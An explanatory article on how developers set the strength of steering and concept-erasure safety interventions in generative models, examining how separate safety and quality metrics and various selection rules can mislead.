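# Choosing the strength of a safety intervention when safety and quality are scored by separate metrics

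## Intervention strength and the two scores used to set it

Generative models of text, images and video can produce nudity, gore, copyrighted characters and other material that their developers want to keep out. A filter can block a request before the model runs or discard the result afterwards. Other methods change the model's internal computation so that a request for harmful material yields something harmless. These methods have an adjustable intervention strength, usually written λ or α. Setting it too low leaves the harmful material in, and setting it too high ruins the output. Developers usually choose the strength by measuring the safety and quality of the outputs separately.

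Such methods are often called steering or concept erasure. Steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates. Concept erasure changes the model's weights or its generation process so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) defines the aim of erasure this way: the edited model should respond to a prompt containing the unwanted concept as the original would have responded to a harmless substitute, and should respond to any other prompt exactly as before. *FADE* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) groups erasure methods for image models into five families: retraining the weights, solving for new weights with a formula, attaching small extra modules, guiding the generation process, and pruning neurons. Steering and erasure overlap, because some steering edits can be converted into weight edits.

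### Activations, layers and video generation

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and passes a new list, called an activation, to the next layer. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and its norm is the arrow's length.

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to compressed versions of real videos, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and repeats a denoising step, in which the network uses the text prompt to predict the noise and a sampler removes some of it. A decoder then turns the result into frames. *Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) steered nine video models, which ran for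 25 to 50 denoising steps and used 28 to 48 layers in each step.

Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* that Wan2.1-14B, an open video model, produces 87,859,200 activation values at a single layer in a single step when making a 41-frame clip. Liao and colleagues observe that an unwanted concept is absent in the early steps, then forms, and finally settles in particular regions of particular frames. REINS, the method of Kundu and colleagues, intervenes only in the first half of the steps, because those fix the scene and the coarse motion while the later ones refine appearance.

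### Finding a direction for unsafe content

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in activation space. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) wrote five pairs of prompts to find the direction for nudity. One pair is "Naked woman bathed in warm sunlight" and the same phrase without the first word. They ran the model on both prompts in each pair, subtracted the safe activation from the unsafe one at a chosen layer, and averaged the five differences. The subtraction largely cancels what the two prompts share, such as the woman and the sunlight, and leaves a direction that points from safe to unsafe.

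Other methods find the direction differently. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) computes the differences for 1,000 pairs in a language model, then transfers the resulting direction to image and video generators through a mapping fitted on harmless text. Kundu and colleagues use no pairs. They generate 500 videos from risky prompts, use a classifier to label each one safe or unsafe, and look for the direction along which the activations depend most strongly on the label. For language models, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) contrasts two opposite answers to the same question.

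The cancelling is never perfect, and Facchiano and colleagues point out that a direction for pornography may overlap with the directions for "woman" or "man", so an edit along it could also disturb those concepts. They therefore confine the edit to a smaller subspace, chosen to exclude whatever varies among about 1,000 neutral prompts. On pornography prompts, the plain direction cut the share of unsafe videos from 44.7% to 18.0%, and the refined one cut it to 13.4%.

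### Adding a direction and removing a component

With a direction in hand there are two basic operations. The first adds it:

h′ = h + λδ

Here h is the activation, δ is a unit vector pointing towards safe content, and λ is the strength. Every activation moves the same distance, regardless of its original value.

The second removes a component:

x′ = x − λ⟨x, r⟩r

Here r is a vector of length 1 pointing towards unsafe content, and the inner product ⟨x, r⟩ measures how far x extends along r. Facchiano and colleagues preferred this form because plain subtraction shifts every activation, including those of harmless videos. If x has no component along r, the inner product is zero and x stays the same.

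A two-dimensional example shows what λ does. Let x = (3, 1) and r = (1, 0), so that the first coordinate is the unsafe component and ⟨x, r⟩ = 3. With λ = 0.5, the edit subtracts 1.5 from that component and leaves (1.5, 1). With λ = 1, it leaves (0, 1), which removes the component entirely. With λ = 2, it leaves (−3, 1), where the component has its original size but the opposite sign. In general, the edit multiplies the component by 1 − λ, so any λ above 1 overshoots zero and reverses the sign. Facchiano and colleagues tried large values, found that they visibly corrupted the video, and settled on λ = 1.

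With addition, no single strength λ removes exactly the unsafe part of every activation. If δ = (−1, 0), a strength of 3 moves (3, 1) to (0, 1), as intended. But the same strength moves (0, 1), which has nothing unsafe in it, to (−3, 1), the same point the overshoot reached.

Designers have added several corrections. Kundu and colleagues rescale each channel of the activation after the addition, because the raw sum produced oversaturated and drifting colours. Liao and colleagues replace the single strength with a gate between 0 and 1, which a small trained network computes for each place, step and prompt. Hong and colleagues use a feedback controller whose correction shrinks as the activation nears a target, but someone still has to choose that target by setting a strength parameter λ.

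The developer can also build the projection permanently into the model's weights. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, feeding it the corrected activation gives W(I − λrrᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix. Because I − λrrᵀ does not depend on x, the developer can compute W(I − λrrᵀ) once and store it in place of W. In the two-dimensional example, this multiplies the first column of W by 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the column is all zeros, so the unsafe coordinate no longer affects that layer's output. The edit adds no computation during generation and leaves no separate steering code that someone who downloads the model could delete, but the developer must choose the strength before release.

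### Why raw strengths do not compare

The best strengths found for REINS vary widely between models. Kundu and colleagues cite 3 for Allegro and 410 for CogVideoX-5B-I2V, although their list of settings gives Allegro 30. The lowest strength in that list is 5, for Wan2.1-1.3B, so the spread is still about eightyfold. A higher strength doesn't necessarily mean a more drastic intervention, because models differ in the size of their activations. The same strength can have little effect on a model with large activations and overwhelm one with small activations.

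*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports mean activation norms of about 1,577 for a Qwen language model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model, each at the layer under study. An added vector of length 10 is 0.6% of the norm in the Qwen model, 1.3% in the Gemma model and 29% in the Llama model.

The relative dose is the norm of the added vector divided by the typical norm of the activations at that layer. Raj estimates this typical norm as an average over unsteered activations, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each activation's own norm. Many papers give neither, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that reporting strength in raw units is still the convention.

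A relative dose of 1 is very large. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activation norms at the steered layers ran from 244 to 391, while the differences between fearful and neutral examples had norms of 33 to 59. A dose of 1 would have been about seven times any contrast in the data. The dose also depends on which activations are averaged to get the norm. In the Qwen model, a strength of 1,000 is a dose of 0.63 by the norm over the prompt, but nearly 1.2 by the norm over the words the model generates, which averages about 840.

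Equal doses also don't guarantee equal effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the force of a coefficient scales with the layer's norm. That norm rose from about 75 to about 188 between layers 22 and 24 of one model, and the same coefficients made the output incoherent at layer 24. Kundu and colleagues found that the best λ grows roughly as the 1.3 power of a quantity that combines the activation norm with the angle between activation and direction. If only relative dose mattered, the exponent would be 1 and the angle would have no effect.

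In the projection formula, λ is already dimensionless, and λ = 1 completely removes the activation's component along the chosen direction in every model. How far the activation moves still depends on the size of that component.

### The safety score and the quality score

Developers have to set the intervention's strength by testing. Nobody can watch every video at every setting, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for the property they care about.

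The safety score is usually the unsafe rate, the share of outputs that an automatic judge flags. Papers also call it the violation rate, the censorship rate or the attack success rate. The judge may be a narrow detector. Poppi and colleagues sample four frames from each video and count the video as unsafe if either NudeNet, which detects nudity, or Q16, which covers a wider range including violence and gore, fires. The judge may also be a general model. Facchiano and colleagues ask GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about each frame and combine the answers into one verdict per video. If the judge is a classifier trained for the purpose, the paper tends to report the complement, the safety rate.

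Quality metrics are more varied than safety metrics. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares the statistics of generated videos with those of real reference videos, and researchers treat lower scores as better. CLIP similarity measures how well an image or video frame matches its caption. VBench is a set of tests for properties such as smooth motion and a consistent subject across frames. VideoAlign is a model trained to judge videos, and Kundu and colleagues use it to count how often the steered video beats the unsteered one. Language-model researchers mostly use accuracy on standard question sets.

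A sweep runs the same intervention at a series of strengths and records both scores at each. Poppi and colleagues tested the video generator Wan2.2 at strengths of −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 and 5. In one configuration, the unsafe rate fell from about 0.75 at −3, where the edit pushes towards unsafe content, to about 0.07 at 5. CLIP similarity peaked between 1 and 3 and then fell slightly. The developer uses the sweep to choose the operating point, which is the strength, layer and any other settings to be used in practice. For their main image results, Poppi and colleagues used a strength of 5 for three of the generators and 3 for the fourth, which was more sensitive. Developers use different rules to choose the operating point, but nearly all base the choice on these two scores.

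The trouble is where the columns come from.

| Work | Safety score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues, video | NudeNet and Q16 on 286 harmful prompts | CLIP similarity on 300 harmless captions |
| Poppi and colleagues, images | NudeNet and Q16 on 4,703 risky prompts | CLIP similarity and a Fréchet distance on 5,000 harmless captions and their original images |
| Li and colleagues, objects | An image classifier on prompts for the erased objects | FVD on a neutral pool of prompts |
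| Facchiano and colleagues | GPT-4o on harmful prompts | FVD against real videos, by harmful category |
| Kundu and colleagues | Purpose-built classifier on 500 prompts | VideoAlign on the same prompts and random seeds |

In the first three rows, safety is scored on videos generated from harmful prompts and quality on videos generated from harmless ones. In the last row, the prompts are the same for both, but two unrelated models score the videos, and the results are reported as separate averages.

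The mismatch matters when choosing strength because many of these methods are designed to act most strongly on harmful prompts. A projection edit subtracts in proportion to the unsafe component, and a harmless prompt has little of it, so a quality test on harmless prompts measures the edit where its effect is smallest. The system of Li and colleagues, for example, combines a light edit of the weights, which on its own leaves the erased objects largely visible, with add-on modules that do most of the remaining erasure and switch on according to the prompt. On most neutral prompts, none of the modules switches on. The FVD on the neutral pool was 158.8, against 147.3 for the unedited model, but this small difference mostly reflects the light edit and gives little information about the videos in which the modules were active.

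## Rules that turn two scores into one strength setting

After a sweep, researchers need a rule for choosing one strength setting from the safety and quality scores. Papers on steering and erasure use several rules, often stated in one line of an appendix, and these can select very different settings from the same data.

The sweep below is an invented example. The win rate is the share of prompts for which a judge model picks the steered video over the unsteered one, so 50% is a tie.

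| Strength | Safety rate | FVD | Quality win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 160 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 158 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 163 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 171 | 30% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 240 | 8% |

Four rules applied to these numbers give four different strengths:

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Highest safety rate | 4 |
| Highest safety rate with FVD no more than 10% above the unsteered model's | 3 |
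| Highest harmonic mean of the safety rate and the win rate divided by 50 | 2 |
| Highest safety rate with a win rate of at least 45% | 1 |

### Choosing the safest setting

The simplest rule is to try a list of strengths and keep the one with the best safety score. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, used it while retraining the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 by reinforcement learning. In their method the model generates images during training, and a second model rewards each image for matching its prompt. If the prompt is unsafe, the method first shifts the vector that represents the prompt:

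z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

Here z is the prompt's vector, v is a unit vector pointing from unsafe descriptions to safe ones, and α is the strength. Training then rewards the model for matching a safer version of what the prompt asked for. α changes the training reward and does not change the activations at generation time, but the developer still has to choose its value. Kumar and colleagues set it to 0.5 by a grid search on the nudity rate over validation prompts. They also mention diminishing returns and a slight risk of over-correction between 0.8 and 1.0, so the nudity rate may not have been their only consideration.

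If safety keeps rising with strength, this rule always returns the highest strength tested. In the invented sweep that is 4, but it would have been 3 if the developer had stopped testing there.

The rule can also select a ruined model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) compared ways of making the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic. One baseline, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic text. It cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.0%, but it raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 16.4 to more than 10 billion. A developer who looked only at toxicity would still have chosen gradient ascent over the paper's proposed method, which left 0.8% of outputs toxic with a perplexity of 16.9.

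### Setting a limit on lost quality

The usual rule is to choose the safest setting whose quality score stays within a set tolerance of the unsteered model's. The tolerance can be an absolute amount or a share of the unsteered model's score.

This rule is older than video steering. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a "task vector". Subtracting a multiple of that vector from the original model makes it forget the task. They chose the multiple on held-out data and tracked accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, as a control. In the smallest of three image models, average accuracy on eight tasks to be forgotten fell from 48.3% to 24.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.9%, or 96% of its original value. The two larger models kept 96% and 97% of their ImageNet accuracy. All three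 results are just above the 95% threshold that became standard for this test. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) states the rule explicitly as the lowest accuracy on the target task while the model retains at least 95% of its performance on the control task.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, allow a larger loss. They studied steering a language model for only the first few tokens (word fragments). They tested nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the model's depth, at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation norm. From these 36 combinations, they chose the one that best produced the desired behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. With the layer fixed, they then used the same 80% rule to choose a strength for each length of intervention, so the strength can differ between the lengths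 they compare.

The four strengths are a factor of ten apart, so the rule's result is coarse. If 0.1 passes the 80% test and 1 fails it, the rule gives 0.1 whether the real limit is 0.15 or 0.9.

A tolerance set on one score does not protect other scores. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured damage by how many responses failed to follow the required answer format. They varied a steering multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, where 1 means a vector as long as the average activation, and chose the strongest steering at which fewer than 10% more responses failed. Even within that limit, the perplexity of the steered text rose in 9 of 12 cases.

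Sometimes no tested strength passes. For three of the six behaviours Kortukov and colleagues tried on the model gpt-oss-20b, activation steering broke nearly every response. The smallest non-zero multiplier they tested was already large, at half the activation norm, so a list with smaller steps might have included a usable setting.

### How REINS chooses a layer

Kundu and colleagues write a tolerance rule for REINS, but they apply it to the choice of layer. They steer at each candidate layer l in turn and choose the one that maximises

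SafetyRate(l), subject to |VQ(l) − VQ₀| ≤ ε and |MQ(l) − MQ₀| ≤ ε

VQ and MQ are VideoAlign's visual quality and motion quality scores, the subscript 0 marks the unsteered model, and ε is the tolerance. At the latest layers, the safety rate reaches 1.0 only because generation collapses, so the limits on quality are essential.

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so the rule limits change in both directions. A layer that improved motion quality by more than ε would fail, as would one that reduced it by more than ε. In the invented sweep, a 1% limit on increases in FVD allows strength 1, where FVD falls from 160 to 158. A two-sided 1% limit rejects strength 1 because FVD changes by 1.25%, and the only setting left is no steering.

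Kundu and colleagues give no value for ε where they state the rule, but they describe it as the allowable degradation, which suggests that they meant a one-sided limit. A two-sided limit could be justified, since a large jump in a quality score may mean that steering changed the videos more than intended. But their own results would often fail it. If VQ and MQ are win rates, as they are in the results, then both baselines are 50%. The reported figures range from 12% for visual quality on one model to 80% for motion on another, so ε would have to be at least 38 points to allow them all.

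It is also hard to tell how much the rule affected the choice of layer. REINS steers the middle layer by default, with a sweep where necessary, and all nine final configurations use exactly the middle layer (block 15 of 30, 21 of 42, 24 of 48 and so on). The sweep may have confirmed the default every time, or REINS may have kept the default without running a sweep.

Strength also complicates the comparison of layers. Kundu and colleagues plot safety and quality across layers at one fixed λ, which is a relatively stronger intervention at some layers than at others. A layer can look unsuitable because the intervention there was too strong, and a sweep over strengths at that layer might have shown it to be suitable.

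### Combining the scores in a harmonic mean

Instead of limiting one score and maximising the other, a developer can merge them. *AxBench* is a benchmark that tests how well different methods make a language model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had a judge model give each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). They combined the three with a harmonic mean:

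H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response that scores 2, 2 and 2 gets a combined score of 2, but one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, even though its ordinary average is 1.33. Frequent mentions of the concept therefore can't make up for incoherence. *AxBench* doesn't test safety, but the formula would work the same way with a safety score in place of the concept score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also aims to maximise this combined score.

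Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each method and concept. They tried 14 strengths on 10 instructions, using five to find the best strength and reporting the score on the other five. Increasing the strength always lowered the instruction score. In later layers, the concept score kept rising more or less steadily with strength, so a rule based on that score alone would have selected the greatest strength tried.

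Five responses per strength is very few. Steering with the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239 out of 2 on average, even at the chosen strengths. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, from three scores of 1, so fewer than one response in four scored above zero. The choice among 14 strengths must often have rested on one or two responses. Scoring on separate instructions keeps the selection from biasing the reported average, but it doesn't make the choice of strength more reliable.

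The harmonic mean of two scores is 2sq/(s + q), where s is the safety rate and q is the quality. The invented sweep measures quality as a win rate, and dividing it by 50 gives the unsteered model a quality of 1. The harmonic means for strengths 0 to 4 are then 0.67, 0.80, 0.82, 0.73 and 0.28, so strength 2 is best. If the developer instead divides the win rate by 100, so that 41% becomes 0.41, the means are 0.50, 0.56, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15, and strength 1 is best even though the videos and judgements are the same.

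Unlike *AxBench*, which takes the harmonic mean of each response's scores and then averages the results, the sweep has only average scores to combine.

### Judging by eye

Some developers choose a strength by looking at the outputs, as Facchiano and colleagues did before settling on λ = 1. Kundu and colleagues describe this procedure most clearly. They used it for a rival to REINS that adds a direction to the noisy video itself instead of to the network's activations. They tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 and aimed to pick the one with the highest safety rate among those that did not produce degenerate outputs. Up to 5, the videos looked the same as unsteered ones and the safety rate did not change. At 25 and above, the videos collapsed into noise or single-colour frames. They reported results at 10, where some videos were still coherent.

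At strength 10, the safety rate was 0.49, against 0.52 without steering, and the steered video won on visual quality only 12.5% of the time. Strengths up to 5 left safety unchanged and the videos intact, so the stated criterion, read literally, favours one of those. With 500 prompts, the 0.03 difference in safety could easily be chance. If so, there is no safety reason to prefer 10, and the loss of quality is a strong reason to avoid it. Choosing 10 makes the rival method look more destructive than it had to be, but doesn't affect the main finding that none of its tested strengths gave a useful gain in safety.

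### The price each rule puts on quality

Every one of these rules implies an exchange rate, meaning the amount of safety a developer would give up to keep a given amount of quality. In the invented sweep it can be worked out. Let quality be the win rate divided by 50, as before. Going from strength 3 to strength 4 raises the safety rate by 0.07 and lowers quality from 0.60 to 0.16, a loss of 0.44. The move is worth making only if a unit of quality is worth less than 0.07/0.44, or about 0.16 units of safety. The same sum for each step gives the full list:

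| Worth of one unit of quality, in units of safety | Best strength |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.16 | 4 |
| 0.16 to 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 4.5 | 1 |
| More than 4.5 | 0 |

Choosing by safety alone sets the price of quality at zero. Any gain in safety, however small, justifies any loss.

A tolerance rule ignores any loss of quality up to a limit and rejects any loss beyond it, regardless of the gain in safety. Under the 10% rule for FVD, the limit is 176, so the developer accepts strength 3, at 171, without asking whether the extra safety justifies the rise from 163. The developer would have to reject a strength with an FVD of 177 even if every video it produced was safe. The two tolerance rules in the example have the same form and both seem to keep quality about the same, but they lead to different strengths. The FVD rule leads to strength 3, which makes sense only if a unit of quality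 is worth at most half a unit of safety. The other rule leads to strength 1, which makes sense only if a unit of quality is worth at least one unit of safety.

Under the harmonic mean, the exchange rate between quality and safety changes along the sweep. For small changes, a unit of quality is worth (s/q)² units of safety, so the lower score counts for more. The rate is 0.5 at strength 1, exactly 1 at strength 2, 2.4 at strength 3, and 39 at strength 4. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid outputs that fail badly on either score. But the rates follow from the formula and the decision to divide by 50, and they needn't match what the developer or the model's users would accept.

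Choosing the strength by eye also involves judging how much quality loss a gain in safety is worth, but nobody records that judgment, and a second person looking at the same videos may judge differently.

### Why a tolerance needs a scale and an error bar

How much a 10% limit lets FVD rise depends on the unsteered model's score. FVD is higher for every model if the reference videos are less similar to the generated ones. Suppose a different reference set added 700 to every FVD in the invented sweep. The unsteered model would score 860 and strength 4 would score 940, a rise of only 9.3%. The 10% rule would then select strength 4, despite its win rate of 8%.

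Rules that require a percentage of the original accuracy have a similar problem. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%. If the unsteered model scores 30%, a rule that requires 80% of that score accepts 24%, which is worse than guessing.

Kumar and colleagues measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the image counterpart of FVD, on ordinary captions. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 37.35 and their retrained version, SafeDiffusion-R1, scored 52.28, a rise of 40%. They attribute the rise mainly to training on synthetic images, which moves the outputs away from the reference photographs, and interpret it as a shift in the kind of image produced rather than a direct measure of visible quality. An older erasure method, UCE, left FID almost unchanged at 37.41. On a standard set of risky prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 182 with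 UCE and 31 with SafeDiffusion-R1. A 10% limit on the rise in FID would rule out SafeDiffusion-R1 and keep UCE, while choosing by the safety score alone would favor SafeDiffusion-R1. Whether the limit is sensible depends on whether the 40% rise reflects worse images, which can't be determined from FID alone.

Noise in the scores matters as much as their scale. For two of their tasks, Zhu and Zhu chose layer and strength on 50 mathematics problems. Suppose the unsteered model solves 40 of them, so that the 80% rule requires 32. A setting whose true accuracy is 60% should fail, because it keeps only three quarters of the original accuracy, but it will solve at least 32 of the 50 problems about one time in three. Among 36 combinations of layer and strength, several such settings may pass, and the rule will tend to select them because stronger steering usually produces more of the desired behaviour.

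Win rates behave the same way. In the invented sweep, strength 2 has a true win rate of 41% and should fail the 45% rule. If the developer compares only 100 pairs of videos, strength 2 passes nearly one time in four, and strength 1, whose true win rate is 48%, fails about as often. With 500 pairs, those chances drop to about 4% and 8%. Sampling error matters less for the 95% rule for task vectors. ImageNet's standard evaluation set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.2 points, and the rule allows a loss of about 3 points.

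### Predicting the strength from activations

A full sweep on a video model is expensive, and Kundu and colleagues offer a shortcut. For each model they compute

ρ = average of ‖h‖ / cos(h, δ)

where h is the activation at the steered layer, averaged over positions in the video, and δ is the safe direction. The cosine measures alignment: it is 1 if the activation already points along δ and 0 if the two are at right angles. The average runs over the steered denoising steps and a set of calibration videos. Across their models, the best strength followed an approximate power law:

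λ ∝ ρ^1.3

A model needs a stronger intervention if its activations are large or poorly aligned with the safe direction. Doubling ρ multiplies the predicted strength by about 2.5. For example, if a model has a typical norm of 100 and a cosine of 0.2, its ρ is 100/0.2 = 500. A second model with a norm of 300 and a cosine of 0.1 has a ρ of 3,000, which is six times as high. If the best strength for the first model is 20, the predicted strength for the second is about ten times that, or roughly 205. According to Kundu and colleagues, the developer can get ρ from as little as one sample and skip the search.

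The formula is unreliable when the cosine is close to zero, because ρ becomes very large and a few such activations can dominate the average. If the cosine is negative, the ratio is also negative and the power law gives no usable strength.

A larger uncertainty is how Kundu and colleagues chose the strengths used to fit the curve. They call these strengths optimal and, in the appendix, attribute them to a sweep over λ described in the method section. But in that section they describe only a sweep over layers and give no rule for choosing λ, so it is unclear whether the fitted strengths were the safest ones, the safest within some limit on quality, or the ones that looked best. The conflicting figures for Allegro also put one of the data points in doubt.

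The formula depends on the rule that produced those strengths. In the invented sweep, the safest setting is four times as strong as the one chosen by the 45% win-rate rule. If that ratio held for every model, switching from the win-rate rule to the safest setting would multiply every predicted strength by four and leave the exponent at 1.3. If the ratio varied with ρ, the exponent would change as well.

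## Why separate averages cannot show that outputs are both safe and good

An average safety score and an average quality score do not determine how many outputs are both safe and good, even when both scores come from the same outputs. Every rule for choosing a strength starts from these two scores and assumes they describe the same outputs, but often they don't.

### Three ways for two scores to be unrelated

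Researchers may compute the two scores on different prompts or with different judges, such as a nudity detector for safety and a model trained to rate videos for quality. They may also average each score separately, so that no single output is judged on both safety and quality.

Safety and quality can be scored by different methods, as long as the results are combined for each output. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) tests an edit to the weights of code-writing models. It measures security with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of vulnerability, and checks whether the code works by running tests on it. The main score counts only programs that pass both the scan and the tests.

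Ratings can be averaged separately even when they describe the same responses. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) averaged each of the *AxBench* ratings (concept, instruction and fluency) over the responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues combine the ratings of each response first. Using just two of the ratings, suppose one response gets 2 for concept and 0 for fluency, and another gets 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so their harmonic mean is 1. Combining the ratings of each response first gives a score of 0, because each response fails on one rating.

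| Work | Different prompts | Different judges | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kundu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arad and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* | No | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | No |

When safety and quality are measured on different prompts, no output has both scores, so they can only be averaged separately. The same is true when quality is measured with FVD, which gives one number for a whole set of videos. Facchiano and colleagues have a safety verdict from GPT-4o on each video, but no quality score for each video. Kundu and colleagues could have counted the videos that passed on both safety and quality, since their judges score individual videos, but they report only the averages.

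### How much two averages determine

Suppose researchers steer a model on 100 risky prompts, generating one video per prompt, and find that 90 videos are safe and 85 are acceptable, meaning not ruined. If none of the 10 unsafe videos are among the 15 ruined ones, 25 videos fail and 75 are both safe and acceptable. If all 10 unsafe videos are also ruined, only 15 fail and 85 are both safe and acceptable.

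In general, let s be the safety rate, q the acceptable rate and b the share of videos that are both. Then

max(0, s + q − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(s, q)

If a share s of the videos pass the safety test and a share q pass the quality test, at most (1 − s) + (1 − q) fail at least one test. The share b that pass both is therefore at least s + q − 1, and it can't exceed the smaller of s and q. With s = 0.90 and q = 0.85, b lies between 0.75 and 0.85.

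Multiplying the two rates, which gives 0.765, is correct only if ruined videos are equally common among the safe and the unsafe ones. This is doubtful because a nudity detector finds nothing in a blank frame, so a collapsed video counts as safe. If every ruined video counts as safe, none is both ruined and unsafe, and b is at its lower limit of 0.75.

The limits on the share of outputs that are both safe and good are close together when either rate is near 100%. On prompts from the SafeSora dataset, Kundu and colleagues report that 99% of steered videos from the model LTX-Video were safe and 62.5% had better visual quality than the unsteered video, so between 61.5% and 62.5% were both. For the version of the model that starts from an image, the figures are 77% and 12%, so the share that were both is between 0% and 12%. These ranges don't measure the share of acceptable videos, because a video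 can look worse than the unsteered one and still be watchable.

The same inequality can prove that a safety score includes ruined outputs. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested PromSec, a method that keeps rewriting a request for code until a scanner finds no vulnerabilities in the result. CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs secure, but 60.0% did not run correctly, so at least 58.5% were rated secure but did not run correctly. The upper limit is useful for checking published figures. Tessa and colleagues also report that 15.5% of the programs passed every security check and the unit tests, but elsewhere they report that 13.3% passed the unit tests, whether or not they were secure. As defined, those two figures can't both be right.

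If researchers measure quality only on harmless prompts, the share of acceptable videos among the risky prompts could be anything from 0 to 1. With a safety rate of 0.90, the share that is both safe and acceptable could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.90. Even a perfect quality score on the harmless prompts wouldn't narrow that range, because a projection edit can leave videos from harmless prompts intact at strengths that ruin videos from risky prompts.

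There are practical reasons for scoring safety and quality on different prompts. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, explain that most security datasets for code have no unit tests, while the tasks in general coding tests are so simple that nearly all the answers are secure. Similarly, harmless prompts rarely produce unsafe videos, and on risky prompts a score such as CLIP similarity penalises a video for leaving out the harmful thing that the prompt asked for.

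### When the ruined videos are the newly safe ones

The problem is worse when a developer wants to know how much steering has improved safety. Suppose that without steering, 50 of 100 videos are safe and all 100 are acceptable. Steering raises the number of safe videos to 90 but makes 15 of the 100 unacceptable. If no safe video becomes unsafe, 40 are newly safe.

If all 15 ruined videos are among those 40, they make up 37.5% of the apparent safety gain. The number of videos that are both safe and acceptable has then risen by 25, from 50 to 75, while the number of safe videos has risen by 40.

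Now suppose the 15 videos that steering ruined are all among the 50 that were already safe and needed no correction. Again, 75 videos are both safe and acceptable, but this time they include all 40 newly safe videos. The developer can tell these cases apart only by comparing each video with the unsteered one from the same prompt.

Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,140 programming tasks and checked every program with three scanners and a set of unit tests. The share rated secure rose from 64% to 73% on one scanner and from 75% to 85% on another. On the third, CodeQL, it started at 99% and barely changed. But the share of programs that passed all their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed the tests and all three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

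Both insecure and secure programs stopped working. Of the working but insecure programs, 20% became secure but stopped working. Of the programs that were already secure and working, 31% stopped working but still counted as secure. For another model, DeepSeek-Coder, Dai and colleagues read the 63 programs that PromSec had made secure but broken. In 92% of them, the vulnerable code had simply been removed.

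### The case for separate scores

Scoring safety and quality separately takes little work. A researcher can use existing tests for both, and doesn't have to decide how much damage makes a video unacceptable. The results are also easier to compare with those of earlier papers that used the same tests.

A combined score can hide whether safety or quality is the problem. A joint rate of 0.72 could mean that every video is acceptable but only 72% are safe, which is a reason to try a higher strength, or that every video is safe but only 72% are acceptable, which is a reason to try a lower one. Similarly, PromSec lowered the joint rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo by eight points because far fewer programs worked, even though the secure share of working programs rose from 63% to 77%. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports the two separate rates beside the joint one for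 this reason.

Strict joint scores also give no credit for partial success, as *Security Tests as Executable Specifications* (2026) concedes. A program that fails one test out of ten scores the same as an empty file. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second joint score that gives a secure program partial credit for the tests it passes.

These are good reasons to publish separate scores. They aren't reasons to leave out the joint rate when each output already has both verdicts.

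### Goodhart's law and a single strength setting

The problems so far would exist even if the developer had picked the strength at random. Choosing it by its scores adds another problem. When people optimise for a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted it to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, not all of which apply to tuning one number.

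Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the true value plus random error, the setting with the highest score probably has both a high true value and an error that raised its score. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this is unavoidable with any inexact measure, so it applies to every sweep.

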